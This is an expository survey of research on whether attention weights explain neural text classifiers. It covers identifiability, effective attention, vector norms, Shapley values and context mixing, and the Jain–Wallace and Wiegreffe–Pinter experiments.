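Suppose an attention head draws on three tokens whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Its output is 2 whether the weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5 or 0, 1 and 0. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would highlight different tokens, and the first set is broader by any measure of spread. But the rest of the model receives the number 2 in both cases, so nothing it does next can depend on which weights produced it.

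A softmax never gives an unmasked position a weight of exactly 0, but different sets of weights can still produce the same output. For example, if three tokens have values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.49, 0.02 and 0.49 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01. The effective number of tokens, calculated from the entropy of the weights, is about 2.2 for the first set and 1.1 for the second.

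### When the output does not determine the weights

In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) work out when this happens in a full-sized model. Let $\alpha$ be the row of weights a head computes at one position, with one entry for each of $n$ tokens. Let $T$ be the matrix whose rows are the value vectors multiplied by the head's output matrix. The head then contributes $\alpha T$. Adding a row $\beta$ to $\alpha$ leaves the contribution unchanged if $\beta T = 0$. In the example, $T$ is the column (1, 2, 3), and $\beta = (1, -2, 1)$ satisfies this condition.

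The rows $\beta$ with $\beta T = 0$ form the null space of $T$. This space has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions, where $d_v$ is the number of entries in a value vector, because $T$ has at most $d_v$ linearly independent rows. So when the text has more tokens than a value vector has entries, infinitely many sets of coefficients give the same output.

An obvious reply is that attention weights are not arbitrary coefficients, because they must be non-negative and add up to 1. An alternative set of weights $\alpha + \beta$ therefore has to meet three conditions:

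$$\beta T = 0, \qquad \sum_j \beta_j = 0, \qquad \alpha_j + \beta_j \geq 0 \ \text{ for every } j$$

The condition on the sum removes at most one dimension, leaving at least $n - d_v - 1$ dimensions. The condition on signs removes none, because softmax weights are all positive and a small enough step in any direction keeps them positive. In BERT, a 2018 Google language model that reads a whole passage at once, $d_v$ is 64. Its weights are therefore non-unique for any text of 66 tokens or more, and for a text of 128 tokens they can move in at least 63 independent directions. With a causal mask, only the positions up to the current one count, so weights that may be unique at the 50th token are non-unique by the 500th. Weights can also be non-unique in short texts, since two positions with the same value vector can exchange weight without changing the output.

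The theorem shows that alternative weights exist, but they may all be close to the original. In the example, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an output of 1.03, and every other set of weights with that output gives the first token between 0.97 and 0.985. Weights of 0.01, 0.98 and 0.01 are just as concentrated but can vary far more without changing the output, because a mixture of the values 1 and 3 can replace 2, while no mixture of 2 and 3 can replace 1.

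### Whether a model could produce the alternatives

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, object that a head's weights cannot take arbitrary values, because the head has to compute them from queries and keys. If each key has $d_k$ entries, the table of scores for a text has rank at most $d_k$. Taking logarithms of an alternative set of weights recovers the scores needed to produce it, up to a constant in each row, so the rank of those scores can be checked. Bhardwaj and colleagues built 1,000 alternatives for each review in a sample of film reviews with 66 to 128 tokens. Every alternative required scores of full rank, which a head with 64-entry keys could not have produced.

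This weakens the original argument but does not refute it, because randomly built alternatives may fail the test while others pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues still consider the weights liable to be non-unique. They also show that the weights can be made unique without reducing accuracy. When they gave a one-layer classifier value vectors of 512 entries, its weights were unique for texts of up to about 380 tokens. With 64-entry keys, this version was more accurate than the standard one on all ten of their datasets, although it also had more parameters.

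A more basic limitation is that Brunner and colleagues' theorem concerns one input at a time, so two heads that give the same output on one text can give different outputs on another. If the third value in the example changes from 3 to 9, weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give an output of 5, while weights of 0, 1 and 0 still give 2.

Agreement on every possible input is a much stronger requirement, and it usually does determine the attention weights. *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024) proves that two attention layers whose heads are all distinct compute the same function only if their parameters match, apart from the order of the heads and changes of coordinates inside each head. Those changes cancel when the head multiplies queries by keys, so the two layers have the same attention weights on every text. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) proves a similar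 result for almost all parameter values in a single layer without a softmax, and *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) extends such results to stacks of normalised layers.

Attention weights are a property of the function an attention layer computes across all inputs, even if they cannot be determined from its output on one text. This offers limited reassurance about language models, because they also contain feedforward networks and only need to work well on the small fraction of inputs that resemble real text.

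### Removing the part that has no effect

If part of the weights has no effect on the output, one can subtract it. Brunner and colleagues split the weights into a component inside the null space and a component perpendicular to it, and call the latter effective attention:

$$\alpha^{\perp} = \alpha - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{null}(T)}\,\alpha$$

For values of 1, 2 and 3, both original sets of weights have the same effective attention, (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). Its entries add up to 6/7, and it ranks the third token highest even when the head gave all its weight to the second. Effective attention keeps only the part of the weights that affects the output, so one could calculate it from the output and the value vectors alone.

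In BERT, effective and raw attention are identical for texts of fewer than 64 tokens, and their correlation falls as texts get longer. Raw attention in the middle layers has a large peak on the separator tokens that mark where a passage ends, but effective attention does not. Sun and Marasović (2021) compare the two on language-understanding tasks in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* and also find that effective attention is less associated with separators. They recommend using effective attention to study transformers because it is by design more relevant to the output.

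Effective attention can contain negative numbers, which are hard to read as shares. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, propose "efficient attention", which subtracts only changes that keep the sum of the weights at 1. It assigns each token exactly one third for both original sets of weights. Efficient attention can also be negative, and Naim and Asher's proof that it cannot is wrong. With values of 1, 2 and 3, weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 become about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

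For the same head output, the third token is therefore the most important under one definition, while all three tokens are equally important under the other. Each method gets a unique answer by adopting a convention, and the output gives no basis for choosing between conventions. Naim and Asher argue that efficient attention plays a causal role, since replacing one set with another changes the model's predictions. But with the value vectors fixed, two sets of efficient attention can differ only if the head's outputs differ. Their experiment therefore confirms that the head's output affects the prediction, but not that tokens with larger efficient weights have larger effects.

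### Large weights on small vectors

Even when the weights are unique, each is only one of two factors in its term of the sum. The other is $f(x_j)$, the value vector after the output matrix has transformed it. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore measures the length of the whole term, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. A token with a weight of 0.8 and a transformed vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08. A token with a weight of 0.2 and a transformed vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.4, five times as much.

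The lengths vary enough in BERT for this to matter. Across 992 passages from Wikipedia, their standard deviation within a head was on average 22% of the mean, and in the most variable head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Separator tokens received large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for these tokens, but only −0.06 for ordinary words. Rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75), while their weights were almost unrelated to frequency (0.06). BERT therefore plays down common words, which a heatmap of attention weights would not show. In a German–English translation model, the lengths also gave more accurate word alignments than the weights.

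The length of a token's contribution is a better guide than its weight to what the token adds, but long vectors can point in opposite directions and cancel. The lengths also depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point. Subtracting 2 from each value in the example gives −1, 0 and 1. Because the weights add up to 1, this lowers the output by 2 whatever the weights are. If a later layer adds the 2 back, the model's final output is unchanged, but the middle token's contribution now has length 0, even if the token has 98% of the weight.

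### From the weighted sum to the prediction

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, follow the calculation as far as the prediction. They analyse a text classifier with one attention layer and a linear final layer, but no residual connection or feedforward network. With one head, and with $w$ for the numbers in the final layer, its output is

$$f = \sum_t \alpha_t\,(w \cdot v_t)$$

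and it rates a review as positive when $f$ is above 0. Suppose two words have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and their values of $w \cdot v_t$ are 1 and −2. They contribute 0.6 and −0.8, so the review comes out negative because of the word with the smaller weight. Attention weights are never negative and so cannot show whether a word counted for or against the result. If $w \cdot v_t$ is 0, the word adds nothing to the sum however much attention it gets.

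Lopardo and colleagues then compare the weights with two methods for explaining a finished model. One is the gradient of the output with respect to a token's vector $x_t$. With $\bar{v}$ for the weighted average of the value vectors, it is

$$\nabla_{x_t} f = \alpha_t\left[\,W^V w + \frac{w\cdot(v_t-\bar{v})}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W^K q\,\right]$$

The term with $W^V$ is the effect of changing the token's value. The term with $W^K$ is the effect of changing its key, which shifts attention toward or away from the token. This shift matters only if the token's value differs from the average. Both terms are multiplied by $\alpha_t$, so attention weights and gradients should correlate to some extent in this model. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

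The other method, LIME, replaces random sets of words with an "unknown" symbol and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. For long texts with no repeated words, they show that a word's LIME score is approximately

$$\beta_t \approx \tfrac{3}{2}\; w\cdot\left(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_t^{u} v_t^{u}\right)$$

where $u$ marks the attention weight and value vector of the unknown symbol at the same position. The score includes the final layer and can be negative, but it depends on the replacement. A word scores close to 0 if it contributes about as much as the unknown symbol would.

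In one review, "popular" was the most important word according to attention, but not according to LIME or any of the gradient methods. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME provide more useful insight than attention weights alone, though they consider no method entirely satisfactory. Their formulas support that conclusion for this classifier, since gradients and LIME account for the final layer and attention weights do not. In a model with more layers, the weights leave out more of the model, but approximation errors may also build up in the formulas.

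### Dividing the credit between tokens

Another approach is to ask what a fair division of credit would require. The Shapley value, from game theory, treats tokens as players who together earn a payoff. If $v(S)$ is the payoff when only the tokens in $S$ are present, the share of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\left[v(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^R)\right]$$

Here $R$ runs over all orders in which the tokens could arrive, and $P_i^R$ contains those that arrive before $i$. A token that never changes the payoff gets nothing, and two interchangeable tokens get equal shares. Suppose either of two words is enough to make a review positive. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant, but the Shapley value gives each half the credit.

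Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention weights cannot be Shapley values. They take the payoff to be the total attention in a group of tokens. Each token that attends to others adds 1 to this total, because its weights sum to 1, so its Shapley value is 1. But tokens receive unequal amounts of attention, so those amounts cannot be the Shapley values. Their argument relies on attention being redistributed among the remaining tokens whenever one is left out. If the payoff is instead the sum of the original weights of the tokens present, those weights are automatically Shapley values.

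Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that attention flow, which treats weights as pipe capacities, does give Shapley values for tokens in the same layer, because blocking one token leaves the flow through the others unchanged. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample in which two tokens can each send 0.5 to a third, which can pass on only 0.5. Either token can supply that 0.5 alone, so the contribution of each depends on whether the other is present. Metzger and colleagues repair the result by calculating each token's maximum flow separately and defining a group's payoff as the sum. The resulting connection to Shapley values is trivial, as they say, because any list of scores would be Shapley values under a payoff defined this way. A Shapley value is only as informative as its payoff, which here is an amount of attention flow. Ethayarajh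 and Jurafsky acknowledge that this payoff does not measure whether the prediction is correct.

### How little each layer mixes

Attention also competes with the residual connection. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, include it in their calculation, along with layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position. They divide the result into a part $c_i$ from other positions and a part $s_i$ from the position itself, and define the context-mixing ratio as

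$$r_i = \frac{\lVert c_i\rVert}{\lVert c_i\rVert+\lVert s_i\rVert}$$

The table gives the average ratio for BERT and for RoBERTa, a later model with the same design.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and vector lengths | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with the residual connection fixed at one half | 48.6% | 47.9% |
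| Vector lengths and the actual residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with layer normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the vector that leaves a BERT attention block at a given position was already there, although the attention weights alone make the layer appear to replace nearly all of it with information from other positions. Attention rollout assumes equal parts of attention and residual connection, so it overstates mixing in BERT models by a factor of about 2.5 to 3. The proportion that comes from other positions also varies widely around its average, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. BERT mixes relatively more context into masked words, which it has to predict, than into unmasked ones.

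Small amounts of mixing accumulate over layers. If the ratio were a true share, and each of 12 layers took 19% from other positions, only about 8% of the original vector would remain at the end. Brunner and colleagues estimated the accumulated mixing in BERT from gradients. A token's own contribution to the vector at its position fell steadily with depth but usually remained the largest, and most of the added context came from nearby words. A weight on "chicken" in an upper layer is therefore a weight on a mixture to which "chicken" probably contributes more than any other token, but possibly much less than half.

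### Why spread can fail in both directions

For any attention head, if the weights stay fixed and the value vector at position $j$ changes, the head's output changes by exactly $\alpha_j$ times that change. A position with a weight close to zero therefore has little direct effect through that head. The spread of the weights supports no comparable conclusion, because it can be high when context has no effect and low when the output depends entirely on context.

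In the first case, a head at the thousandth token spreads its attention evenly over all thousand positions. Its normalised entropy is 1, its effective number of tokens is 1,000 and its mean attention distance is 499.5 tokens. If its value vectors are all zero, the head contributes nothing, and the model can predict from the current token alone, through the residual connection. Deleting the other 999 tokens would then leave the prediction unchanged. Zero vectors are an extreme case, but the value vectors of BERT's separator tokens come close to zero, and the small transformers of Haggi-Mani and Rish did no better with attention than matching networks did without it.

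The opposite case can arise with only a second layer. In the earlier example, with weights of 0, 1 and 0 on values of 1, 2 and 3, the 2 could be the average of the first and third values, computed by an earlier layer and stored at the middle position. The upper head has an entropy of 0 and appears to use one token, but its output depends entirely on the two tokens with no weight. If the first value rises from 1 to 5, the average and the output both rise from 2 to 4.

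Measuring entropy in every layer would reveal the broad attention in this transformer's lower layers, but it would not show how much context the recurrent classifiers in the dispute over attention as explanation use. A BiLSTM can gather information from a whole review into one hidden state without using attention, and its single attention layer can then put all its weight on that state.

### Balanced brackets

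These examples are artificial, and training might favour weights that are easy to interpret. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tests this on a task simple enough to analyse completely, which is predicting brackets in a Dyck language with limited nesting depth. A Dyck language consists of balanced brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model needs to know the most recent bracket that is still open. The natural method is a stack, in which the last bracket opened is the first to close, and an easily interpretable head would attend to the most recent open bracket.

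Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. To predict optimally at every length, the second layer must satisfy a balance condition, which requires the contributions of a matched pair of brackets to cancel out. Inserting matched pairs into a sequence does not change which closing bracket is correct, but if each pair made a net contribution, the total would eventually outweigh the information about the bracket that is still open. The condition is necessary as long as every bracket's value vector survives normalisation, and sufficient for a suitable construction with a large enough feedforward network.

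Many attention patterns meet this condition, including uniform attention. For the sequence "([]", let the value vectors be $a$ for "(", $b$ for "[" and $-b$ for "]". With equal weights, $b$ and $-b$ cancel and the average points in the direction of $a$, which identifies the unclosed bracket. Layer normalisation corrects the length, and the feedforward network converts the result into the answer. The entropy of the weights is at its maximum, although the answer depends on a single unclosed bracket. Measuring vector lengths would not help either, because "[" and "]" contribute long vectors that cancel. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with attention fixed to be uniform, and these models were more than 99% accurate.

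When the weights were learned through training, two-layer models with one head reached at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack, and the patterns varied with the random starting point. Across 40 starting points, the average squared difference between two models' patterns on a test sequence was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. With one simple fixed first layer, the difference fell to 0.24, so a tightly constrained design can make the patterns much more consistent.

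Attention patterns that look meaningful can also mislead. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer model to copy its input, and its attention head attended mainly to closing brackets. The model can copy through its residual connection, and attending to brackets doesn't help it do so, even though the pattern looks like a rule about brackets.

Wen and colleagues conclude that inspecting attention patterns or single weight matrices is not enough to establish which algorithm a transformer uses. They do not rule out that methods tracing a computation through several components could do this, or that interpretable patterns sometimes appear. Their theorem shows that other solutions exist, and their experiments show that small models learn them. Neither shows how often large language models learn such solutions, because natural text may constrain the weights more or less than brackets do.

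*On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy, 2022) reports a similar gap in classification tasks where only a small segment of the input determines the answer, so attention should fall on that segment. Training sometimes produced accurate models whose attention did not identify it. Training methods that encourage sparse attention made the weights more interpretable, which suggests that the problem comes partly from training and not only from the mathematics.

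## Replacing the weights: Jain and Wallace, Wiegreffe and Pinter

Different attention weights can give the same output, so the heatmap for a prediction may be only one of many that fit it. Two papers from 2019 tested whether this happens in trained models, and they disagree about what it implies. Jain and Wallace gave trained classifiers very different attention weights and found that the predictions often hardly changed. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that attention weights mean little apart from the model that computes them, and ran four tests. Both papers' firm conclusions are about recurrent networks with one attention layer. Other researchers later tried similar tests on transformers.

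### Models and datasets

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights faithfully explain predictions, the weights should agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and replacing them with very different weights should change the prediction. They call the replacement weights counterfactual attention.

They trained separate models on twelve datasets. Seven require a choice between two labels, for example whether a film review is positive or whether a hospital discharge summary belongs to a patient with diabetes. Four involve answering questions, one about CNN news articles and three about very simple artificial stories from a collection called bAbI. The last, SNLI, requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The question-answering and SNLI models attend to the words of the passage or the first sentence, and the attention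 scores also depend on the question or the second sentence.

Jain and Wallace's main model was a BiLSTM, but they also trained a simpler "averaging" model with no recurrent network. It passes each word's vector separately through a small layer before attention combines the results, so a weight on "waste" applies only to that word. They also tried convolutional networks and two ways of computing attention scores, a small feedforward network and the scaled dot product. The choice of scoring method made little difference.

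### Do the weights agree with other measures?

One of the measures they compared with attention is the input gradient, which they computed while keeping the attention weights fixed. The other is leave-one-out importance, the change in the output when the model runs again without the word. For each text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention and by each measure, and compared the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$:

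$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A value of 0.37 means that the two rankings put about 68% of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The table shows the mean correlations, with a range where they differed between classes or between the three bAbI tasks.

| Dataset | Average tokens | BiLSTM, gradients | BiLSTM, leave-one-out | Averaging model, gradients |
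|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentiment of sentences) | 19 | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 179 | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Tweets (adverse drug reactions) | 20 | 0.45 | 0.29–0.40 | 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 115 | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| AG News (world or business) | 36 | 0.35–0.42 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.75–0.77 |
| Diabetes | 1,858 | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
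| Anemia (acute or chronic) | 2,188 | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| CNN questions | 761 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, three tasks | 8–421 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.11–0.31 | 0.66–0.84 |
| SNLI | 14 | 0.36–0.42 | 0.43–0.44 | 0.53–0.59 |

For the BiLSTMs, every mean correlation is positive but none reaches 0.5. On the long hospital records the correlations are always statistically significant, but this is largely because long texts provide more words to compare. The averaging model's correlations are much higher on every dataset, and Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's are lower because its hidden states mix information from different words.

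Some of the averaging model's advantage is built into the comparison. With the attention weights held fixed, the gradients for word $t$ in the two models are proportional to

$$\alpha_t\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t} \ \ \text{(averaging)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_s \alpha_s\;\theta\cdot\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_t} \ \ \text{(BiLSTM)}$$

In the averaging model, a word's gradient contains its own attention weight as a factor, so the gradient and attention rankings must agree to some extent. In the BiLSTM, a word affects the hidden states at every position, so its gradient depends on all the weights. Leave-one-out importance has no such built-in link to attention, but its correlation with attention was also higher in the averaging model than in the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average.

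Low values of $\tau$ could also come from noise. A film review contains many words that hardly matter, and their arbitrary order lowers the correlation even if attention picks out the few important words correctly. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but reply that noise should also lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out importance. On every dataset except SNLI, those two agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. They accept that attention might still agree with the other measures on the top few words, and that neither gradients nor leave-one-out importance is the truth about what matters. They also say that how high the correlation "should" be is subjective. Wiegreffe and Pinter found this part of the paper convincing.

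### Shuffling the weights and searching for different ones

Testing counterfactual attention requires one measure of how much the prediction changes and another of how much the weights change. For predictions, both papers use total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the class probabilities:

$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_1,\hat{y}_2)=\frac12\sum_{c}\left|\hat{y}_{1c}-\hat{y}_{2c}\right|$$

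If a model lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.90 to 0.85, and so raises "negative" from 0.10 to 0.15, the distance is 0.05. For attention weights they use the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each set of weights with the average of the two, $\bar\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\frac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_1\,\|\,\bar\alpha)+\frac12\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_2\,\|\,\bar\alpha), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

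The divergence is 0 for identical weights and has a maximum of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, when no position has a nonzero weight in both sets. If three words have weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, swapping the first two weights gives a divergence of 0.31.

Jain and Wallace first randomly shuffled each text's attention weights across positions 100 times, keeping the hidden states fixed, and recorded the median change in the prediction. For the film review in which "waste" received a large weight, the median change was 0.006. In many other texts, shuffling also hardly changed the prediction, even though one word had received most of the attention.

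They then searched deliberately for a set of weights as different as possible from the original that would leave the prediction almost unchanged. For each text, an optimiser looked for $k$ sets of weights $\alpha^{(1)},\dots,\alpha^{(k)}$ that maximise

$$\sum_{i}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\hat\alpha\big)+\frac{1}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{JSD}\big(\alpha^{(i)},\alpha^{(j)}\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}^{(i)},\hat{y}\big)\le\epsilon$$

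where $\hat\alpha$ and $\hat y$ are the original weights and prediction. The second sum makes the sets differ from each other as well. The allowed change $\epsilon$ was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering, which has more possible answers. In practice the optimiser paid a heavy penalty for exceeding the limit, and Jain and Wallace counted only the sets that stayed within it.

For a large share of texts in most datasets, the best set of weights came close to the maximum divergence of 0.69. In the film review, the search moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace point out that "waste" and "was" cannot both be the word responsible. Texts in which one word had a very large weight were only somewhat harder to manipulate.

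The clearest exception was the diabetes task. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot, and the search found no very different weights that preserved it. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in these records indicate diabetes almost by themselves, so the prediction changes sharply when those words get little weight. Records of patients without diabetes contain no such words, and their weights could be changed almost arbitrarily with little effect on the prediction.

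The limit of 0.01 is less strict than it looks for confident predictions. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of about −4.6 in the model's final layer, and 0.001 to about −6.9, so replacement weights could make the score 50% larger in magnitude and still count as leaving the prediction unchanged. Many of the examples are predictions this confident, so "the same prediction" sometimes means the same predicted class with a noticeably different score.

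### Weights that no model computed

Wiegreffe and Pinter first published their two objections to the counterfactual experiments in a blog post. Jain and Wallace then revised their paper to address some of the criticism.

One of Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections is that "Attention Distribution is not a Primitive". Jain and Wallace detached the weights from the layer that computes them and inserted numbers that layer might never produce for any text. But a model's layers train together, so the final layer learns to work with the weights the attention layer supplies. Jain and Wallace also searched for replacement weights separately for each text, so no single model had to produce them all. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that Jain and Wallace never showed that a model with such attention exists. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (2019) makes the similar point that nobody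 would have relied on the replacement weights as explanations, since the model doesn't produce them. In their revised paper, Jain and Wallace concede that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce the replacement weights.

The detached test can still show whether the final layer needed a particular hidden state. If attention moves from "waste" to "was" and the score stays at 0.01, then the hidden state at "was" contained enough information for a negative verdict, and the final layer did not need the one at "waste". This is true even if the attention layer would never produce those weights, and it is a problem for anyone who takes the heatmap as evidence that the verdict depended on "waste".

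Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is that "Existence does not Entail Exclusivity". They regard attention as providing *an* explanation, and the existence of another doesn't make it false. For example, a hostile review may contain ten damning words, any three of which would be enough to classify it as negative. They also think Jain and Wallace were bound to find alternatives, because a two-way classifier combines the weights of a whole review into a single number. In the question-answering examples, the replacement weights often moved to another occurrence of the correct word, which is hardly a rival explanation. Whether one sufficient explanation is enough depends on what the explanation is for. Jain and Wallace had considered that a model might have several good explanations. They would want it to highlight all of them, but they accept that others might be satisfied with one.

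### Is attention needed at all?

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their tests on six of the seven classification datasets, leaving out the tweets about drug reactions because some of the tweets were no longer available. They used a BiLSTM equivalent to Jain and Wallace's and reproduced its performance before changing anything.

In their simplest test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the same model with every attention weight fixed at $1/T$ for a text of $T$ tokens. The F1 score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews. On the other datasets, it differed by only 0.009 for SST, 0.008 for 20 Newsgroups and 0.004 for AG News. They comment that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They dropped the two news datasets and kept SST as a borderline case.

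The lowest correlations for any of the classification tasks, 0.05 to 0.14, came from 20 Newsgroups, where a model that ignores attention does nearly as well. This weakens part of the evidence against attention, because if the final layer gives much the same answer whatever the weights are, training does little to make the weights informative. But this can't explain all the low correlations. Attention was least necessary on AG News, yet the correlations there were about as high as those for film reviews and anemia.

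The test also shows that attention weights alone are not enough to tell whether a model needs them. A BiLSTM on AG News produces a heatmap for every article that looks as meaningful as any other heatmap, and finding out that the model could do without the weights requires training a second model.

### How much weights vary between training runs

A divergence of 0.5 between two sets of attention weights is hard to judge without knowing how much the weights vary between training runs. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained eight models that differed only in their random starting point and compared their attention on the same texts.

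On SST, the weights were surprisingly stable. On the diabetes task, they varied a lot for patients without the disease, even between ordinary models. This makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive, because retraining alone can produce large differences.

The same result also gives a reason to doubt how useful the heatmaps are. If two ordinary training runs give similar predictions but very different heatmaps for the same patient, a doctor who sees one heatmap learns about that training run and perhaps little about the record. The two models may really use different words, in which case both heatmaps could be accurate, or the words may not matter much in either model. Comparing the weights of different runs cannot distinguish these possibilities.

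### Giving the weights to a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter tested whether the weights contain useful information about words by transferring them to a small network that processes each word separately. They fixed the network's attention weights for each text and trained the rest of it to classify the texts. The better the network performs with a given set of weights, the more those weights help to pick out informative words. The table shows F1 scores for four sources of weights.

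| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the small network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In the small network, the weights from the ordinary BiLSTM beat both equal weights and the network's own learned weights on all four datasets. The advantage was large for diabetes and negligible for SST. The small network with the BiLSTM's weights also outperformed the BiLSTM with uniform attention. So the weights mark words that help with the task, and a different kind of model can use them, which shows that they are not arbitrary.

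The experiment doesn't establish that the weights explain the BiLSTM's predictions. The weights could be highest on the most informative words in a review even if the BiLSTM's prediction depended on something else. The BiLSTM also processes the whole text before it computes the weights, so they can carry some of the information it extracted from context. If its hidden states already encode a mixed review as negative, and it then concentrates attention on the negative words, the small network can easily classify the review. Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that the weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent", and the experiment supports that.

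### Training a whole model to attend differently

The last row of the table comes from the most elaborate of the four tests, which answers the objection that Jain and Wallace's weights belonged to no model. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete new BiLSTM, the adversary $\mathcal{M}_a$, to copy the predictions of the ordinary model $\mathcal{M}_b$ while attending to different positions. For each text, its loss is

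$$\mathcal{L}(\mathcal{M}_a,\mathcal{M}_b)=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

Training minimises this quantity, which keeps the adversary's predictions close to the original model's while pushing its attention away from the original model's. A larger $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on the difference in attention. The adversary must use the same parameters for every text, including test texts that were not in its training data.

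The table gives the most accurate adversary for each dataset among those with an average divergence above 0.4.

| Dataset | F1, ordinary model | F1, adversary | TVD | JSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

These adversaries classify about as well as the originals, but their attention differs by more than a swap of 0.8 and 0.1 between two words, and in some cases by much more. On film reviews, an adversary trained with no pressure to attend differently ($\lambda = 0$) had a TVD of 0.011 and a JSD of 0.043. A larger $\lambda$ raised the JSD to 0.615 but the TVD only to 0.022, and the F1 score stayed at 0.905. On SST, the JSD could rise to about 0.62 with almost no loss in performance. But on the diabetes task, the F1 score fell to 0.690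 at a JSD of 0.646, slightly worse than with uniform attention.

Wiegreffe and Pinter plotted the change in predictions against the change in attention, and admitted that most of the curves support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate. They also found that Jain and Wallace's method exaggerates how easy it is. The method searches for new attention weights separately for each text, which changes attention more, for the same change in the prediction, than any single trained model could. In one film review that begins "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while Wiegreffe and Pinter's trained adversary gave several words weights above 0.1.

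When Wiegreffe and Pinter used the adversary's weights in the small network, performance fell to 0.700 on film reviews and 0.592 on SST, well below what equal weights achieve. The anemia task was an exception, which they attribute partly to the few telltale words in its positive cases and partly to an adversary that stayed closer to the original. They take the poor results elsewhere as evidence that adversarial weights are not as good an explanation as the original weights, because the adversarial weights have lost the information about words that ordinary training provides.

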